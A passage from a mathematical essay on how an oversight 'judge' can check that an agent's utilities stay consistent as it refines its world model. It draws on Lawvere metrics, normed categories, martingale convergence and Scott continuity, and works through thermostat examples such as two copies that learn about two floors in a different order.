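To measure either of these errors, the judge only needs to assign a penalty to each map the agent uses, not a distance to every pair of models. *Cauchy convergence in V-normed categories* (Clementino, Hofmann and Tholen, 2024) studies such penalties in general. It requires that the map from a model to itself that changes nothing has a penalty of 0, and that the penalty for following one map with another is at most the sum of their penalties.

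A judge who will accept a total distance of 0.2 can certify a series of updates by allowing 0.1 for the first, 0.05 for the second, and half as much each time after that. The total then stays below 0.2 however many updates there are. It isn't enough for the distances to shrink towards zero. If the k-th update adds 1/k, the total passes 10 after 12,367 updates and keeps growing. The halving scheme soon leaves almost no room for correction, though, so a long-lived agent would probably need occasional direct comparisons with its first model.

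Clementino and colleagues also derive a directed distance from one model to another by taking the lowest cost of any map from the first to the second. This distance doesn't record which map was used. For the agent with two rooms, two maps have zero cost but give opposite utilities, so the judge cannot tell from the distance which one the agent used. It is safer to record the maps themselves.

The judge also has to choose which changes to penalize. In one of Clementino and colleagues' examples, a map's penalty is the logarithm of the largest factor by which it stretches distances, or 0 if it stretches none. If one map doubles a distance and the next triples it, the combined factor is 6, and log 2 + log 3 = log 6. A judge could apply this to gaps between utilities. If an agent stretches a gap by 1% at each update, the gap is about 2.7 times as large after a hundred updates, and the penalties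 add up to the logarithm of that factor.

But shrinking carries no penalty. Clementino and colleagues describe a sequence of number lines on which the length of a unit falls from 1 to 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. None of the maps between them is penalized, yet in the limit the unit has length zero. An agent whose preference for warmth over cold shrank from 10 to 5, then 3.3, and so on could become indifferent in the same way. The agent that kept switching between temperature and time of day also lost its preference. To prevent this, the judge has to penalize shrinking as well as stretching.

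### Orderings and distances as one structure

In 1967, William Lawvere noticed that the triangle inequality resembles the rule for composing maps. In *Metric spaces, generalized logic, and closed categories*, Lawvere (1973) developed this observation into a single definition that covers both orderings and distances. Both assign a value to every pair of things, and the values obey the same two laws.

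| | Ordering | Directed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Value attached to a pair | true or false | a cost from 0 to ∞ |
| Way of combining two values | "and" | addition |
| Law for one thing | x ≽ x is true | the cost from x to x is 0 |
| Law for three things | if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z | the cost from x to z is at most the cost from x to y plus the cost from y to z |
| Functions that fit the structure | monotone maps | maps that never increase costs |

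*Notions of Cauchy completeness for normed categories* (Hofmann and Tholen, 2025) states the two laws for any suitable system of values. Neither law requires distances to be symmetric or different things to be a positive distance apart. Lawvere considered the usual definition of a metric, which adds both requirements, "too hastily fixed".

An ordering is therefore a directed distance that takes only two values, 0 for "true" and ∞ for "false", which Lawvere glosses as "unattainably expensive". In the other direction, *Canonical Extensions of Quantale-Enriched Categories* (Kurz and Tzimoulis, 2026) turns a distance x into a degree of truth e⁻ˣ between 0 and 1, so that adding distances becomes multiplying degrees of truth. A step of distance 0.1 is about 0.905 true, and two such steps together are 0.905 × 0.905 ≈ 0.819 true.

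The judge can treat an ordering and a distance as versions of the same measure, and only has to choose how many costs to allow between 0 and ∞. An exact refinement can have a cost of 0, an approximate one a finite cost, and a change with no acceptable map a cost of ∞. The judge can also measure the distance between values as the largest gap between a block's old utility and its new average. Both criteria are then covered by requiring that this distance never exceed the cost of the map. If the cost is zero, the gap must be zero, which is monotonicity with averages, and if the cost is small, the gap must be small.

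This works only if the distance stays directed. Taking the larger of the distances in the two directions, as Le Cam's distance does, hides which model has more detail. Lawvere recommends leaving this step until the end of a calculation, because the asymmetry carries information.

Fritz and Perrone (2018) combine an ordinary distance with an ordering in *Stochastic order on metric spaces and the ordered Kantorovich monad*. On the number line, their method assigns zero distance to moving up and the usual difference to moving down. A judge with a metric on models could similarly assign zero distance to refinements and a positive distance only to other changes. Lawvere's definition does not determine those positive distances, so the judge still has to decide how bad each kind of error is.

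### Where an endless series leads

If an agent never stops refining its model, its values may still settle. Nested bounds on a state's utility always settle in the weak sense that each approaches a limit, since the lower bound can only rise and the upper bound can only fall. But the two limits may differ. Suppose the bounds on a dry warm room are 5 − 5/2ᵏ and 10 + 5/2ᵏ after k updates. They start at 0 and 15 and approach 5 and 10. Every update passes the test, but the bounds never get close enough together for the agent to tell whether the room's utility is 6 or 9.

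Average transfer does better if it averages a fixed utility. Suppose every fully detailed condition of the world has a utility within fixed bounds, the probabilities never change, and each model gives a block the average utility of the conditions in it. Then splitting a block doesn't change the average over it, so the utilities of the successive blocks that contain the actual condition of the world form a martingale. By the martingale convergence theorem, they converge with probability 1. The limit is the average utility given every distinction that the agent ever draws. If the agent never learns to notice damp, the limit still averages over damp and dry rooms.

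The bounds matter if the agent has no fixed utility and makes up new ones as it goes. Suppose "warm" is worth 10. At each update, the agent splits its most valuable kind of warm room into two equally likely halves, doubles the utility of one and gives the other 0. The average is always 10, so every update passes. After ten updates, one kind of room with 1/1,024 of the probability is worth 10,240 and all the others are worth 0. In the limit, a warm room is worth 0 with probability 1, so the goal has disappeared. With an upper bound of 15, the judge would have rejected the first split.

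Bounds on utilities also limit the number of large changes. Under average transfer, the changes at different updates are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to at most the variance of the final utilities. If utilities lie between 0 and 15, that variance is at most 15²/4, or about 56, so at most 56 updates can change utilities by a root mean square of 1 or more. These large changes can come at any time, so a thousand small changes in a row don't show that the agent's values have settled.

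#### Continuity without a metric

Another notion of continuity, named after the logician Dana Scott, uses only the ordering. The limit of a series of ever finer models is the coarsest model that refines them all. A rule that assigns bounds to models is Scott-continuous if it is monotone and its bounds at the limit are exactly what remains after applying the bounds from every model in the series.

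For example, suppose an agent's utility equals its position on a line from 0 to 10, and each update reveals another digit of the position. The bounds on utility might be 3 to 4, then 3.1 to 3.2, then 3.14 to 3.15. Only one number lies within all of these bounds, and a Scott-continuous rule must assign that utility to the limiting position. Another rule might keep the bounds at 0 to 10 after any finite number of digits and assign an exact utility only in the limit. That rule is monotone but not Scott-continuous, because its bounds don't narrow at all before the limit.

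This definition compares bounds only by whether one range lies inside another, so the judge cannot use it to work out how many updates to wait for. The width of the range might shrink as 1/10ᵏ, which takes two updates to reach 0.01, or as 1/k, which takes a hundred. Both rules can be Scott-continuous. The judge needs a distance to state a rate of convergence, but it can be a distance between utilities rather than between models.

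#### Convergence along maps

Once each map between models has a numerical size, called its norm, the judge can test whether the models themselves converge. Clementino and colleagues call a series Cauchy if, for every tolerance, all the maps between sufficiently late models have norms below that tolerance. Any series whose successive maps have norms with a finite sum is Cauchy, but defining its limit is harder.

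An earlier definition by the mathematician Kubiś required maps from the series to its limit whose norms, or sizes, approach zero, along with the usual condition for a limit in category theory. His own example shows that a series can then have two very different limits, a and b. Every member maps to both with norm zero, but the maps between a and b have infinite norm in both directions. Clementino and colleagues add the condition that a map out of the limit must have the norm that the corresponding maps from the members eventually have. The map from a to b has infinite norm even though the maps from the members to b have norm zero, so a is not a limit, and b fails for the same reason. Limits that meet the stronger condition are unique up to maps with norm zero in both directions. Even then, a judge would have to check that those maps preserve utilities.

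### Two routes to the same model

Suppose two copies of an agent learn the same things in a different order and end up with the same final model N. Let f and g be the two copies' composed maps from N to the original model M. Exact transfer gives a final state x the utility U(f(x)) in one copy and U(g(x)) in the other. These utilities are equal for every x and every possible U if and only if f and g are the same map.

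They differ in the following case. The original model has one room, which is warm or cold with equal probability, and "warm" is worth 10. The house actually has two floors. One copy gets an upstairs sensor first, takes "the room" to mean the upper floor, and later learns about the lower one. The other copy does the reverse. Each floor is warm half the time, independently of the other, and the heating affects both floors in the same way.

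| State of N | Probability | Utility if the agent learned about upstairs first | Utility if it learned about downstairs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| both floors warm | 0.25 | 10 | 10 |
| only upstairs warm | 0.25 | 10 | 0 |
| only downstairs warm | 0.25 | 0 | 10 |
| both floors cold | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Every step on both routes is an exact refinement, so it has length zero, and both copies have an expected utility of 5. Neither the total length nor the expected utility reveals a problem. But the copies disagree on half of the states, and if there is only enough fuel for one floor, they will heat different floors. The judge can find the disagreement by comparing the composed maps state by state. A record of where the original thermometer hung would then show which copy is right.

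A single agent can provide a similar check if its series of updates returns to the original model. The composed map should then send every state to itself. If it sends "warm" to "cold", some step was wrong, even if each step passed when tested on its own.

Under average transfer, the routes can disagree even when the composed maps agree, because the agent chooses some utilities at each split. One copy might first split warm rooms into dry and damp, with utilities of 12 and 4. The other might first split them into day and night, with utilities of 16 and 4. Suppose day and night are equally likely and independent of damp, and all utilities must lie between 0 and 15. Both pairs average 10, but the second copy's 16 already breaks the upper bound, while the first copy's utilities are within the bounds. If both copies averaged the same fixed utility over the final blocks, the order of learning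 would make no difference. The judge could use the designer's detailed judgements as that fixed utility, where the designer has any.
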